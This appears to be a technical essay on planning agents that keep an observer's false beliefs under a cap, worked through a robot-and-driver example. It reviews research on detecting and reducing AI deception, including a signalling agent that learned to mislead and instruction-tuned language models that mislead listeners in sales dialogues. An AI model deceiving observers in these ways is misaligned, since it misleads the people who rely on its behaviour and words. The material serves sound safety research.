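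The check on the predicted belief cannot be applied directly. The robot should average the driver's possible beliefs using its own probabilities for what will happen, rather than the driver's. Before the first junction, the driver thinks a right turn and a left turn equally likely, and the average of the two resulting beliefs is 0.5. But the robot knows which way it will turn, so this average is not useful for judging the plan.

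Suppose the driver misreads 10% of turns and the belief is now 0.6. A right turn leads to 0.692 with probability 0.9 and to 0.5 with probability 0.1, for an average of 0.673. This is over the limit of 0.65, so the search can reject the turn without sampling its results. A left turn averages 0.519 and passes, although it can also lead to 0.692. When there are so few outcomes, the planner should check each one instead of relying on the average.

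Zhitnikov and Indelman's search also relies on a safe way to do nothing. A vacuum cleaner can avoid collisions by staying where it is, but a robot may have no such safe option at a junction, because waiting there may give the driver evidence. The search must therefore also work backward from dead ends, as the exact method does.

Finally, an agent can often improve its own belief by looking around, as in LightDark, but this does not correct the driver's belief. To do that, the robot has to make moves or send messages that the driver will notice. The robot also gets less feedback about errors in its model. If its belief about its own position is wrong, its sensors will probably reveal this before long, whereas a driver with a wrong belief may give no sign.

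### Following a gradient

Another option is to adjust the policy directly, without a tree. This requires knowing how a small change in the policy changes the observer's beliefs. Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, show that one can calculate this for a privacy problem in which an agent wants an observer to remain as uncertain as possible about a secret, such as whether the agent is in a certain state at the end. They measure this uncertainty with conditional entropy, the average uncertainty that remains after the observer has seen everything it can.

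The calculation writes the probability of a sequence of observations $y = (o_0, \dots, o_T)$ as a product of matrices:

$$P_\theta(y) = \mathbf{1}^\top A^\theta_{o_T} \cdots A^\theta_{o_0}\, \mu_0$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters. Each entry of $A^\theta_o$ is the probability of showing the observer $o$ in one state and then moving to another. These matrices depend on the policy only through its action probabilities, so the whole product is differentiable in $\theta$ if those probabilities are. The observer's posterior is a ratio of two such probabilities, and the entropy is a function of the posterior, so both have gradients. When there are too many observation sequences to list, the algorithm estimates the gradient from a sample of them.

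Shi and colleagues alternate between increasing the entropy and updating a multiplier that keeps the task reward above a minimum. The method finds a policy that no small change can improve, but a very different policy could be better. It constrains the task reward and puts the belief in the objective, which is the reverse of a posterior cap.

Their observer knows the policy, so a change of policy changes what the observer concludes from the same evidence. The driver in the two-bay example has a fixed idea of how robots behave, which makes the gradient simpler. Suppose the robot always turns right at the first junction and turns right again with probability $q$. The driver's average peak belief is $0.6 + 0.092q$ and the probability of a breach is $q$, so both increase smoothly with $q$. But the highest belief in any possible history jumps from 0.6 to 0.692 as soon as $q$ is above zero, and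 this jump can't be predicted from a gradient. Many learned policies also give every action a nonzero probability, so they can satisfy an average or chance limit but not a per-history cap, unless something else blocks the forbidden actions.

### Removing influence or replacing the policy

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) compares two ways to stop a learning agent from becoming deceptive. The first, path-specific objectives, trains the agent as if its actions had no influence on the other player's decision, so it gains nothing by misleading that player. The second, shielding, tests each new policy for deception and keeps the old one if the new one fails.

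In the first game, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 for not being attacked and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. If it always defends, the target never attacks, and the signaller earns 2.9 on average. An honest signaller retreats when weak and is then attacked, so it earns 2.8 on average. The agent learned to always defend when it had no safeguard, but both safeguards led it to the honest policy.

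In the second game, the agent sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a signal to a target who bets on the number. The agent gets a reward when the bet is right, but in a tenth of games it earns more if the target bets on the next number up. The target does best to believe the signal, even if the agent misleads it in those games. Shielding produced the best honest policy, which is to report the number every time. Path-specific objectives produced nothing useful, because the agent can earn a reward only by influencing the bet. Training with them removes that influence, whether honest or deceptive, and so makes every policy equally good.

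Path-specific objectives would not help in the example of the robot and the driver either, because the robot's reward already ignores what the driver thinks. Removing that influence from training would still leave the robot turning right twice. The shield that Sahbane and colleagues used would also allow this plan. It classifies a policy as deceptive only if the agent intends to cause the target's decision, the target believes something false, and the agent does not believe it. The robot does not intend to cause the driver's decision. A shield for this case would have to check the driver's posterior against the cap.

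In the first game, the result of such a test depends on whether the limit applies to the level of the belief or to its movement. If the signaller always defends, defending carries no information, and a target who knows this still assigns probability 0.9 to the signaller being strong. When the signaller is weak, this belief is false and exceeds a cap of 0.65. But defending has not raised the belief, so a limit on movement would permit the policy that Sahbane and colleagues set out to prevent.

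The authors describe their work as a proof of concept. Both games last a single step, the target's policy never changes, and the best policies are simple enough to work out by hand. The test for deception checks every possible setting of the game, which would be impractical in a larger game. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from, and nobody knows whether it converges to a good one. For example, a robot that starts with left-left and only ever proposes right-right would have every proposal rejected, so it would keep earning 7 and never discover right-left.

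### Copying a planner that follows belief rules

A planner can obey rules about beliefs by construction, but it needs an explicit estimate of the belief at every moment and may be too slow for a moving robot. In *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents*, Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues (2026) run the planner in a simulator beforehand and train a neural network to imitate it. The network acts directly on camera images, without separately estimating its belief.

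They tested this on a kind of scavenger hunt. An agent searches several rooms for a hint that shows whether to go to a circle, a square or a triangle. It may guess only once. It fails if it hits a wall or guesses before it is certain, even if the guess is right.

The planner assumes that the hint is in the most likely place, goes there and plans again if it isn't. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that planning of this kind must end after a limited number of attempts if the agent's observations are free of noise and nothing it does closes off part of the search. They then made two changes to an existing method for imitating planners:

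- The training puts extra weight on the moments when the planner switches from one task to another. Otherwise the network tends to continue with whatever it is doing, because that is the correct prediction most of the time.
- When the network succeeds on its own in not much more time than the planner would need (about 10% longer), its own attempt becomes training data. Otherwise the planner's solution does, if there is one.

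The trained network succeeded in more than 90% of hunts, whether the hint was a picture or a sentence. Reinforcement learning with a carefully designed reward succeeded in at most 5%, despite at least 50% more simulated experience. One of the reinforcement learners found the hint almost every time but never learned to use it. Each result comes from a single training run, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

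The network was trained on buildings with three to six rooms and did less well in larger ones, with a success rate of 80% for eight rooms, 50% for twelve and 36% for eighteen. The failures include collisions and wrong guesses as well as guesses made too early, so these figures do not measure how often the network broke the rule about certainty. Christoffersen and colleagues note that the trained network has no formal certificate, even though the planner follows the rules.

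The rule in the scavenger hunt concerns what the agent itself knows. To apply the method to a posterior cap, a designer could have the planner track the driver's belief in the simulator and train the network on plans that stay within the cap. The network would have to estimate from the history how much more misleading evidence the driver could see before the posterior exceeded the cap. It might learn this for common routes and get it wrong on longer ones, so the designer would still need a separate check on the driver's modelled posterior.

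### Training dialogue models on a listener's beliefs

The problem is harder with language models, because an utterance can mean almost anything and no one can list the possible histories. In their 2025 paper on dialogue, Abdulhai and colleagues begin with a simple, trusting listener. The world consists of $k$ facts, each true or false, such as whether a house has a garage. The speaker can state a fact correctly, misstate it or leave it out. The listener takes each statement to be true with probability $1 - \varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, a single false statement about the garage raises the probability the listener gives to the falsehood from 0.5 to 0.9.

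Real conversations do not come divided into such statements, so Abdulhai and colleagues ask a separate language model what the listener would believe at each point. Their measure, belief misalignment, compares the listener's beliefs before the conversation, $b^0$, and after the speaker's $n$ utterances, $b^n$, with the facts $\phi$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b^n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b^0 \rVert_1\Big)$$

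The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences over all the facts. Before Abdulhai and colleagues rescale the score to run from 0 to 1, a positive value means the listener has moved away from the truth.

As a test of the measure, 20 people rated how deceptive 60 dialogues were on a scale from 1 to 5. The dialogues covered selling a house, giving nutrition advice, asking for a donation and dividing up a set of items. Belief misalignment correlated with these ratings at 0.788. The next best measure, which adds up changes of belief in any direction, reached 0.738. Measures that have a language model judge each utterance separately, for example by counting falsehoods, had correlations between 0.58 and 0.67.

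Belief misalignment measures movement only between the start and end of a conversation, so as a limit it would miss a false belief that rose and fell again in between. It also adds up the errors across all facts. Suppose a buyer starts at 0.5 on each of three true facts, and the seller truthfully raises the probability of two to 0.9 but lowers that of the third to 0.1. The errors change by −0.4, −0.4 and +0.4, so the total improves, although the buyer is now badly wrong about something that may decide the purchase. A separate cap for each important proposition would catch this.

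Abdulhai and colleagues found that standard safety training did not reliably lower the score. In the house-selling task, the instruction-tuned version of a large Llama 3.1 model scored 0.67, compared with 0.20 for the version before that training. Asking the instruction-tuned model to be truthful did not help; it scored 0.75. The models are from 2024, so these figures may not describe current systems.

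The researchers then trained the smaller Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, on the house-selling task. They used about 9,700 dialogue pairs and held back another 2,400 for testing. In the reinforcement learning runs, the speaker's reward, given at the end of each conversation, included a penalty for misleading the listener.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
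| Imitation of example dialogues | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of a filtered set of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning (REINFORCE) | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO, a widely used algorithm that changes the policy in small steps, reduced misalignment by 77.6% compared with the standard model. The average task reward fell by about a quarter, although Abdulhai and colleagues say that performance did not suffer significantly. Imitating filtered dialogues roughly halved misalignment with almost no loss of reward, so it may be the better choice for a designer who has no fixed limit to meet.

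The listener's beliefs in these experiments come from a language model, in both training and testing. A speaker trained against that model could learn phrases that score well under it but still mislead people. The human ratings show that the measure works on ordinary dialogues. Testing whether it still works after training would require asking people what they believe after talking to the trained speaker.

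## Setting the safety margin and testing the plan

The cap applies to a modelled belief, so errors in the robot's model of the driver matter. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) raises a similar problem for readable plans, because the planner has to judge its own plan as an observer would, and that observer may have an inaccurate picture of the planner. The robot's model already accounts for the driver not having heard about the roadworks, but it may still have the driver's expectations slightly wrong. A plan predicted to leave the driver's belief at 0.6 may actually leave it at 0.66. A designer can allow for this by lowering the cap by an amount that depends on how wrong the model could be.

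### How the errors add up

In log-odds, the driver's belief is a starting value plus one term for each action seen. Suppose the robot's estimate of the starting value is wrong by at most $e_0$, and its estimate of each term is wrong by at most $h$. In the worst case, all the errors point the same way, so after $t$ actions

$$|L_t - \hat L_t| \le e_0 + t h$$

where $L_t$ is the driver's true log-odds on the false type and $\hat L_t$ is the robot's estimate. The true belief is sure to stay within a cap $c$ if

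$$\hat L_t \le \ln\frac{c}{1-c} - e_0 - t h$$

The same margin works with several false types if the cap covers all of them together. If each type's log-odds against the truth are off by at most $e$, the sum of the types' odds is off by a factor of at most $\exp(e)$.

In the two-bay example, if $h = 0.15$ and the robot knows the prior, a right turn moves the driver by between 0.255 and 0.555, rather than exactly 0.405. This range corresponds to a driver who expects a robot bound for B to turn right with a probability between 0.56 and 0.64.

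The simplest method is to subtract the margin for the whole plan, $2h = 0.30$, at every step. This lowers the log-odds limit from 0.619 to 0.319, which is equivalent to a probability cap of 0.579. One right turn would take the driver's belief to 0.6, so the robot has to choose left-left, for a reward of 7.

The fixed margin is stricter than necessary. After the first junction the driver has seen only one turn, so at most one error can have occurred, and a cap of 0.615 is enough. After the second junction the cap falls to 0.579. Right-left gives 0.6 and then 0.5, which are below both caps, so the robot keeps its reward of 8. The fixed margin reduced the reward by one and gave the driver no extra protection.

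Zhitnikov and Indelman remark that nobody had explained how to choose a different threshold for each depth of the plan in chance constraints on a robot's safety. The formula above gives a threshold for each depth when the observer's evidence adds up in log-odds.

Using a single $h$ for every action is also crude. An error in $\beta$ has a larger effect where the wrong turn wastes more distance. At a junction where the difference in Q-value between the turns is three times the usual size, a value of $\beta$ that is 37% too low would cause an error of 0.45 instead of 0.15. A small error in the probability of a rare action can also have a large effect. If the driver gives an odd manoeuvre a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01, the log-odds change by 0.69. The safe version of the formula replaces $th$ with the sum of the separate bounds for the actions in the plan.

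### How much error the plan can take

Without a margin, the right-left plan is sensitive to the driver's prior. If the driver starts at 0.55 for B instead of 0.5, one right turn raises that belief to 0.647, just within the cap. Starting from 0.56, the same turn raises it to 0.656, so an error of six percentage points in the starting belief is enough to put the plan over the cap.

How far a plan moves the driver's belief also depends on the rationality parameter $\beta$. If the driver's true $\beta$ is twice the robot's estimate, a single right turn moves the belief to 0.692, as far as two right turns would under the original model. The right-left plan stays within the cap if the true $\beta$ is no more than 53% above the estimate.

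These tolerances are for one error at a time. If the designer sets aside 0.15 of log-odds for the first turn, only 0.064 remains for the prior, so the driver's starting belief in B may be at most 0.516. Few designers will know a stranger's prior to within two percentage points, so the choice is often between learning more about the driver and taking left-left.

### Why long plans run out of room

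The worst-case margin grows with every action the driver sees, but the cap is fixed. With $h = 0.15$, the margin exceeds the whole budget of 0.619 at the fifth junction. From then on, the robot can be sure of complying only if it has moved the driver toward the truth. After 20 junctions, the modelled belief in B must be below 0.085.

The robot can still manage this, because a left turn lowers the log-odds by at least 0.255 whatever the error. A right turn may raise them by 0.555, so over a long route the robot needs about 2.2 left turns for each right turn. If $h$ is larger than 0.405, even a left turn might not lower the log-odds. With $h = 0.45$, a route of only left turns fails at the fourteenth junction.

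At that point only two kinds of plan remain. The robot can do nothing, if the driver draws no conclusion from its standing still, or it can show the driver something that rules out B completely, because then no finite error in the log-odds matters.

Research on persuasion contains the same retreat to full disclosure. In *Preparing for the Worst but Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022), the sender fears that Nature will give the receivers further information and coordinate their actions against her. *Acquiring irrelevant information as a commitment* (2026) restates the paper's result that the most she can guarantee herself is what she would get by revealing everything. She does not have to reveal everything, because she chooses, from all the policies that achieve this guarantee, the one that does best if her own conjecture is right. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion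 under Approximate Best Response* (2024) gives an example where the sender has to disclose the state, because the receiver might choose a harmful action whenever the posterior leaves any doubt.

Small errors need not cause such a large loss. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) shows that a sender who knows the receiver's utilities only within small intervals generically does almost as well as one who knows them exactly. "Generically" excludes knife-edge cases, such as a cap of exactly 0.6 in the two-bay example, where any tightening would rule out right-left.

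Zu, Iyer and Xu (2021), in *Learning to Persuade on the Fly*, put a rate on the cost. Their sender is a platform that recommends content without knowing how good the content usually is. It makes only recommendations that users would want to follow under every prior within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its estimate. The platform's loss is at most

$$\frac{4\varepsilon}{p_0^2 D}$$

where $p_0$ is the smallest probability that any state can have, and $D$ measures how much room each action has in the space of beliefs. The loss therefore grows at most in proportion to the error, but the constant can be large. With two states, $p_0 = 0.3$ and a user who changes action at 0.5, the bound is about $89\varepsilon$. Utility in this model runs from 0 to 1, so the bound is empty once $\varepsilon$ passes 0.011.

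### Making the margin smaller

The worst-case sum assumes that the errors at different junctions can all add up in the same direction. Often they have a common cause, such as a wrong $\beta$, and then they partly cancel. A driver who reads right turns too strongly also reads left turns too strongly, so a right turn followed by a left turn returns that driver's belief to exactly 0.5. If the robot alternates right and left for 20 junctions and $\beta$ is the only thing in doubt, its estimate is never off by more than one step's error. The worst-case formula would give a margin 20 times as large.

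If the errors are unrelated and average zero, a statistical bound can replace the worst case. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random errors, their total exceeds the following margin with probability at most $\delta$:

$$h\sqrt{2t\ln(1/\delta)}$$

For 20 junctions and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 1.64 instead of 3.0, and the final cap is 0.264 instead of 0.085. It helps only from about the sixth junction, because the worst case is smaller for shorter plans. It also gives no protection against a shared error, which grows in proportion to $t$. A designer should use it only for the error that remains after estimating the common causes.

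The most direct remedy is to find out what the observer thinks. *Explicability? Legibility? Predictability? Transparency? Privacy? Security?* (2018), a survey, reports that early work on explicable planning tried to learn an unknown observer model from people's feedback. It adds that a model learned this way probably reflects people's limited ability to calculate, whereas most other work assumed a perfectly rational observer. When the agent can't ask, it can learn from behavior instead. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the receiver knows how likely each state is but the sender does not. The sender looks at what similar people did in earlier cases, without having seen the messages they acted on. In a courtroom example, these observations are enough to guarantee a conviction rate of 40%.

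Asking the driver during the route also resets the accumulated error. If the robot learns the driver's belief to within 0.1 in log-odds after every third junction, the margin never exceeds $0.1 + 3 \times 0.15 = 0.55$, and the cap never falls below 0.517. This works when the cap is on the level of belief. If the limit is instead on how far the belief moves, the robot must keep measuring from the original prior, or it could push the driver a little further after every answer.

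Zu and colleagues' platform replans on fresh estimates in this sense. It starts with a wide set of possible priors and narrows the set, sometimes slowly, as it sees more content. With two states, 1,000 rounds and a guarantee that fails at most about 3% of the time, the platform discloses everything for roughly the first 80 rounds under their formula.

Finally, the agent can use an action to correct the belief. If the robot sends the "going to A" message and then turns right twice, the modelled log-odds end at −0.575. Adding the full margin for three observed actions gives −0.125, or a belief of at most 0.469, so the shortest route stays within the cap even with the margin. This result depends on the driver's trust in the message matching the model to within the same 0.15. The message would not change the belief of a driver who thinks robots say "going to A" regardless of where they are going.

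*Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning on Human Mental State* (2022) describes a planner that works this way. It tracks how a human partner's beliefs will develop and adds a message when they differ from the facts in a relevant way, without telling the human everything. However, its model leaves out what people infer from not seeing something. If the human wrongly believes that the pasta is in the kitchen, then stands in the kitchen and sees none, the modelled belief doesn't change. Here the error only makes the planner send an unnecessary message, but the same kind of gap could cause a planner with a cap to miss a breach.

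### Robust planning and what it costs

A more general method is to plan against a set of models. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* defines a robust constrained MDP as one in which each limit must hold under the worst transition model in the set. For a posterior cap, the uncertain transition is from the driver's current belief to the next.

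The set of possible transition probabilities can come from data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate these probabilities from samples and keep an interval around each, wide enough to contain the true value with high confidence. Their shield has a violation budget, which is the allowed probability of a breach. At each step, it permits a randomized choice of action only if, under the worst probabilities in the set, the expected budget needed afterward is no larger than the current budget. They prove that every policy the shield permits is safe for the whole set, and that it permits every safe policy. In their experiments, shields built on single best estimates sometimes failed to keep the agent within the limit.

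Suppose some drivers read turns twice as strongly as the rest. Right-left moves these drivers' belief to 0.692. In a survey of 200 drivers, 16 (8%) are of this kind. Right-left would satisfy a 10% chance limit if that were the true share, but Hoeffding's inequality only guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the true share is below 16.7%. A robust planner would therefore take right-left in 60% of runs and left-left in the others, for an average reward of 7.6. If a survey of 4,000 drivers again found 8%, the upper bound would be 9.9% and the planner could take right-left every time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also found that the reward recovers as data accumulate.

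The adversary in their model may pick new probabilities after every history. A real driver behaves in much the same way from one junction to the next, so this shield is likely to be too cautious for a long route, for the same reason as the worst-case sum.

Engineers more often keep one model and tighten the constraint. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) enlarges each obstacle and moves the walls inward by the largest expected position error. How much this reduces performance depends on how much room the original constraint left. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) measures the size of the feasible region with the Slater constant $\zeta$, the gap between the limit and the cost of the most cautious policy. If the designer tightens an average limit by $\Delta$, the agent can comply by using the most cautious policy a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of the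 time and its old policy the rest.

For the average limit of 0.65, the most cautious plan is left-left at 0.5, which leaves a gap of $\zeta = 0.15$. Tightening the limit by 0.03 uses a fifth of that gap, so the reward falls a fifth of the way from 9.34 to left-left's 7, a loss of 0.47. If the gap were half as large, the same tightening would move the reward two fifths of the way. A small gap also makes the limit harder to learn. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), the number of samples sufficient for zero violation grows with $1/\zeta^2$, so halving the gap quadruples it. No such smooth formula exists for a per-history cap on fixed plans, where the reward changes in jumps.

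In experiments, caution interfered little with an agent's task when a safe route to the goal existed, but much more when the goal lay next to danger. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) tests a planner that evaluates each step by the average cost over the worst 10% of the states the agent might be in, rather than over all of them. In a pursuit task, this cut the time spent in danger areas from 4.03 steps per run to 0.04, and the agent still caught its target every time. In a task where the agent had to push an object past an obstacle, it reduced collisions by about 40%, but the agent reached the goal in only 27–33% of runs, compared with 59–71% for the other planners. The robot's situation is like the pushing task, because its shortest route is also the misleading one.

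For an observer, this would mean penalizing a plan for the average false belief across the worst tenth of plausible drivers. This penalty is less strict than planning for the single worst driver, but it still prevents good results with easy drivers from masking bad results with difficult ones.

Allowing no violations can also hamper learning. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a simulated car trained with zero tolerance used only 10.0 of a cost budget of 25, because the multiplier enforcing the limit could never fall. A tolerance of 0.0001 gave the highest return at every budget.

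### Several observers, several propositions and sampled beliefs

When more than one person is watching, the cap must hold for each person's belief, and these requirements can conflict. Suppose a second driver knows about the roadworks and expects a robot bound for A to turn right nine times in ten at each junction. For this driver, a left turn is strong evidence for B. Left-left raises the second driver's belief in B to 0.8 at the first junction, and right-left leaves it at 0.727. Right-right stays within the cap for the second driver but exceeds it for the first, so no route satisfies the cap for both. Sending a "going to A" message and then turning right twice satisfies it, because the message lowers both drivers' odds on B before the robot moves.

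The usual tool for chance limits is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. To keep the total chance of a breach below 10% for five drivers and two propositions each, it is enough to keep each of the ten chances below 1%. The bound needs no assumption about how the breaches are related, so it is stricter than necessary when they tend to happen together, as they do when all five drivers watch the same right turn.

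Risk accumulates over time steps in the same way. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) guarantees safety with probability at least $(1-\delta)^M$ over $M$ measurements. With $\delta = 0.01$, the guaranteed probability is 82% after 20 measurements and 37% after 100. To guarantee 95% over 20 measurements, $\delta$ has to be about 0.0026, close to the 0.0025 that the union bound gives.

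Sampling adds another error. When the observer chooses among many hypotheses, such as every point where the robot might park, the planner may represent the observer's belief by a set of sampled hypotheses, called particles. If the particles are independent draws from the modelled belief, checking two steps with 95% confidence requires a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2N)}$ in probability for $N$ particles. With 200 particles, the margin is 0.096, which lowers the cap to 0.554 and rules out right-left. With 2,000, it is 0.030, and right-left is allowed. Checking more steps increases the margin only slightly, because the number of steps appears inside the logarithm. For 20 steps and 200 particles, the margin is 0.122.

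Real particle beliefs carry unequal weights, which makes the bounds looser. Pariente and Indelman prove an error bound that also shrinks with $1/\sqrt{N}$, using a union bound over the time steps. For 20 steps, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula requires over 8,000 particles even in the easiest case. They still got good results with 200 in their experiments, and they call the theoretical requirement conservative. A designer can reasonably use fewer particles than the formula requires, but can then only test, not prove, that the sampling error is small.

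### Testing against observers the planner did not assume

Checking a plan against the model used to make it tests only whether the planner works. The useful test keeps the plan fixed and changes the observer. The table gives the driver's peak belief under the right-left plan for 16 observers, who differ in their prior for B and in how much they infer from each turn. The planner assumed a prior of 0.5 and the normal $\beta$.

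| Prior for B | Half $\beta$ | Normal $\beta$ | 1.5 times $\beta$ | Twice $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.501 | 0.551 | 0.600 | 0.648 |
| 0.50 | 0.551 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.692 |
| 0.55 | 0.600 | 0.647 | 0.692 | 0.733 |
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.692 | 0.734 | 0.771 |

Right-left stays within the cap for ten of the 16 drivers. Left-left stays within it for all of them, because its peak is the prior. Whether right-left is acceptable depends on how common the drivers in the lower right corner are, which the table does not show. The test should also include observers who reason differently, such as one who suspects the robot of managing impressions, because no value of $\beta$ reproduces that reasoning.

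The designer can also run the plan on observers drawn at random from a realistic population and count the breaches. If 299 independent runs produce no breaches, the breach rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a plan with a 1% breach rate would have a probability of $0.99^{299} = 0.0495$ of producing none. One breach raises the number of runs needed to 473, and two raise it to 628.

The rule is easy to misuse. Running a fixed plan 299 times against the same simulated driver gives no more evidence than running it once, because nothing varies between runs. Repairing the plan after each failure and testing again also weakens the result. If five successive versions all have a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes 299 runs without a failure is about 22%. A designer who expects to test five versions should require 459 clean runs of each, which keeps that chance below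 5% by the union bound.

Larger tests can often stop early. In *Simplified Continuous High Dimensional Belief Space Planning with Adaptive Probabilistic Belief-dependent Constraints*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) accept or discard a plan as soon as the remaining samples cannot change the result. If a test of 1,000 observers allows 50 breaches, the planner can reject the plan at the 51st breach or accept it at the 950th success. They also fix the required share of successes and find the strictest threshold that the plan meets, which is often more informative for a designer than a pass or fail result. In the table, moving the cap from 0.65 to 0.70 raises the number of compliant cases from 10 to 13.

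Such tests are needed because a limit inside a planner protects people only if it keeps the actual failure rate low, and it may not. In *ConstrainedZero*, Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024) trained a planner that uses a neural network to estimate its own probability of failure. With a fixed limit of 1% on that estimate, the agent failed in 66% of runs of the LightDark problem. With a limit of 5% on a carbon storage problem, it failed in 69%. When the search could adjust its internal threshold, the failure rates matched the targets of 1% and 5%, although the adjusted threshold is never stricter than the target. A fixed threshold can leave the search with no permitted action, whereas the adjusted one always leaves at least one. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting the threshold can also cause deviations from the target.

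### Asking real observers

Simulated observers share their designer's assumptions, so the plan also has to be tested by asking people what they believe. The psychological evidence for the observer model that Miura and Zilberstein use is a correlation, which isn't enough for a cap because a cap depends on the actual level of belief. If every driver's belief were exactly 0.1 higher than the model's, the correlation would be perfect, but right-left would take every driver to 0.7 instead of the predicted 0.6. The ratings that Abdulhai and colleagues collected for their dialogue measure have a similar limitation, since people rated how deceptive a conversation was rather than reporting what they believed afterward.

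A suitable study would pause a recording of the robot's route before and after each junction and ask people how likely it is that the robot is going to B. The answers give $h$ directly. If someone's answer moves from 0.5 to 0.64 after a right turn, it has shifted by 0.575 in log-odds. The model predicted 0.405, so the error is 0.17, and a margin based on 0.15 would not cover this person. Asking about goals may make people more attentive than a driver with other things to do, so some participants should answer only at the end.

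The designer can set the whole margin from data by recording each participant's largest error anywhere on the route and using the largest of these as the margin. With a random sample of 59 people, this margin covers at least 95% of the population with 95% confidence, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. It replaces the worst-case sum and includes any shared errors. It is valid only for that route and for people like those in the sample, and the designer should check it with a second group before anyone relies on it.

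### Signs of a bad set-up

Some faults show up in the planner's ordinary output, before any study with people:

- The plans sit exactly at the cap. An optimizer uses all the room it gets, so this is normal without a margin, and it means that any driver slightly more impressionable than the model will be over. If the errors are symmetrical, that is half of all drivers. The optimizer also tends to find the plans about which the model is too lenient.
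- Results vary widely between runs. Either the search has not had time to settle, or the agent is mixing very different plans to meet an average limit. A histogram of peak beliefs separates the two, because the second produces distinct clusters.
- The limit never binds. The cap may simply be generous, but the observer model may also be dead. With $\beta$ at zero, the modelled driver learns nothing from any turn, stays at 0.5 and approves every route. Giving the planner a plan that is plainly misleading, and checking that it refuses, takes a few minutes.
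- The planner often finds no permitted plan. The margin may be too wide for the length of the route, the observers may start above the cap, or the agent may lack any action that corrects a belief. Frequent failure matters even when a sensible fallback exists, because the fallback is then what the agent mostly does, and it needs the same tests as the plan it replaces.
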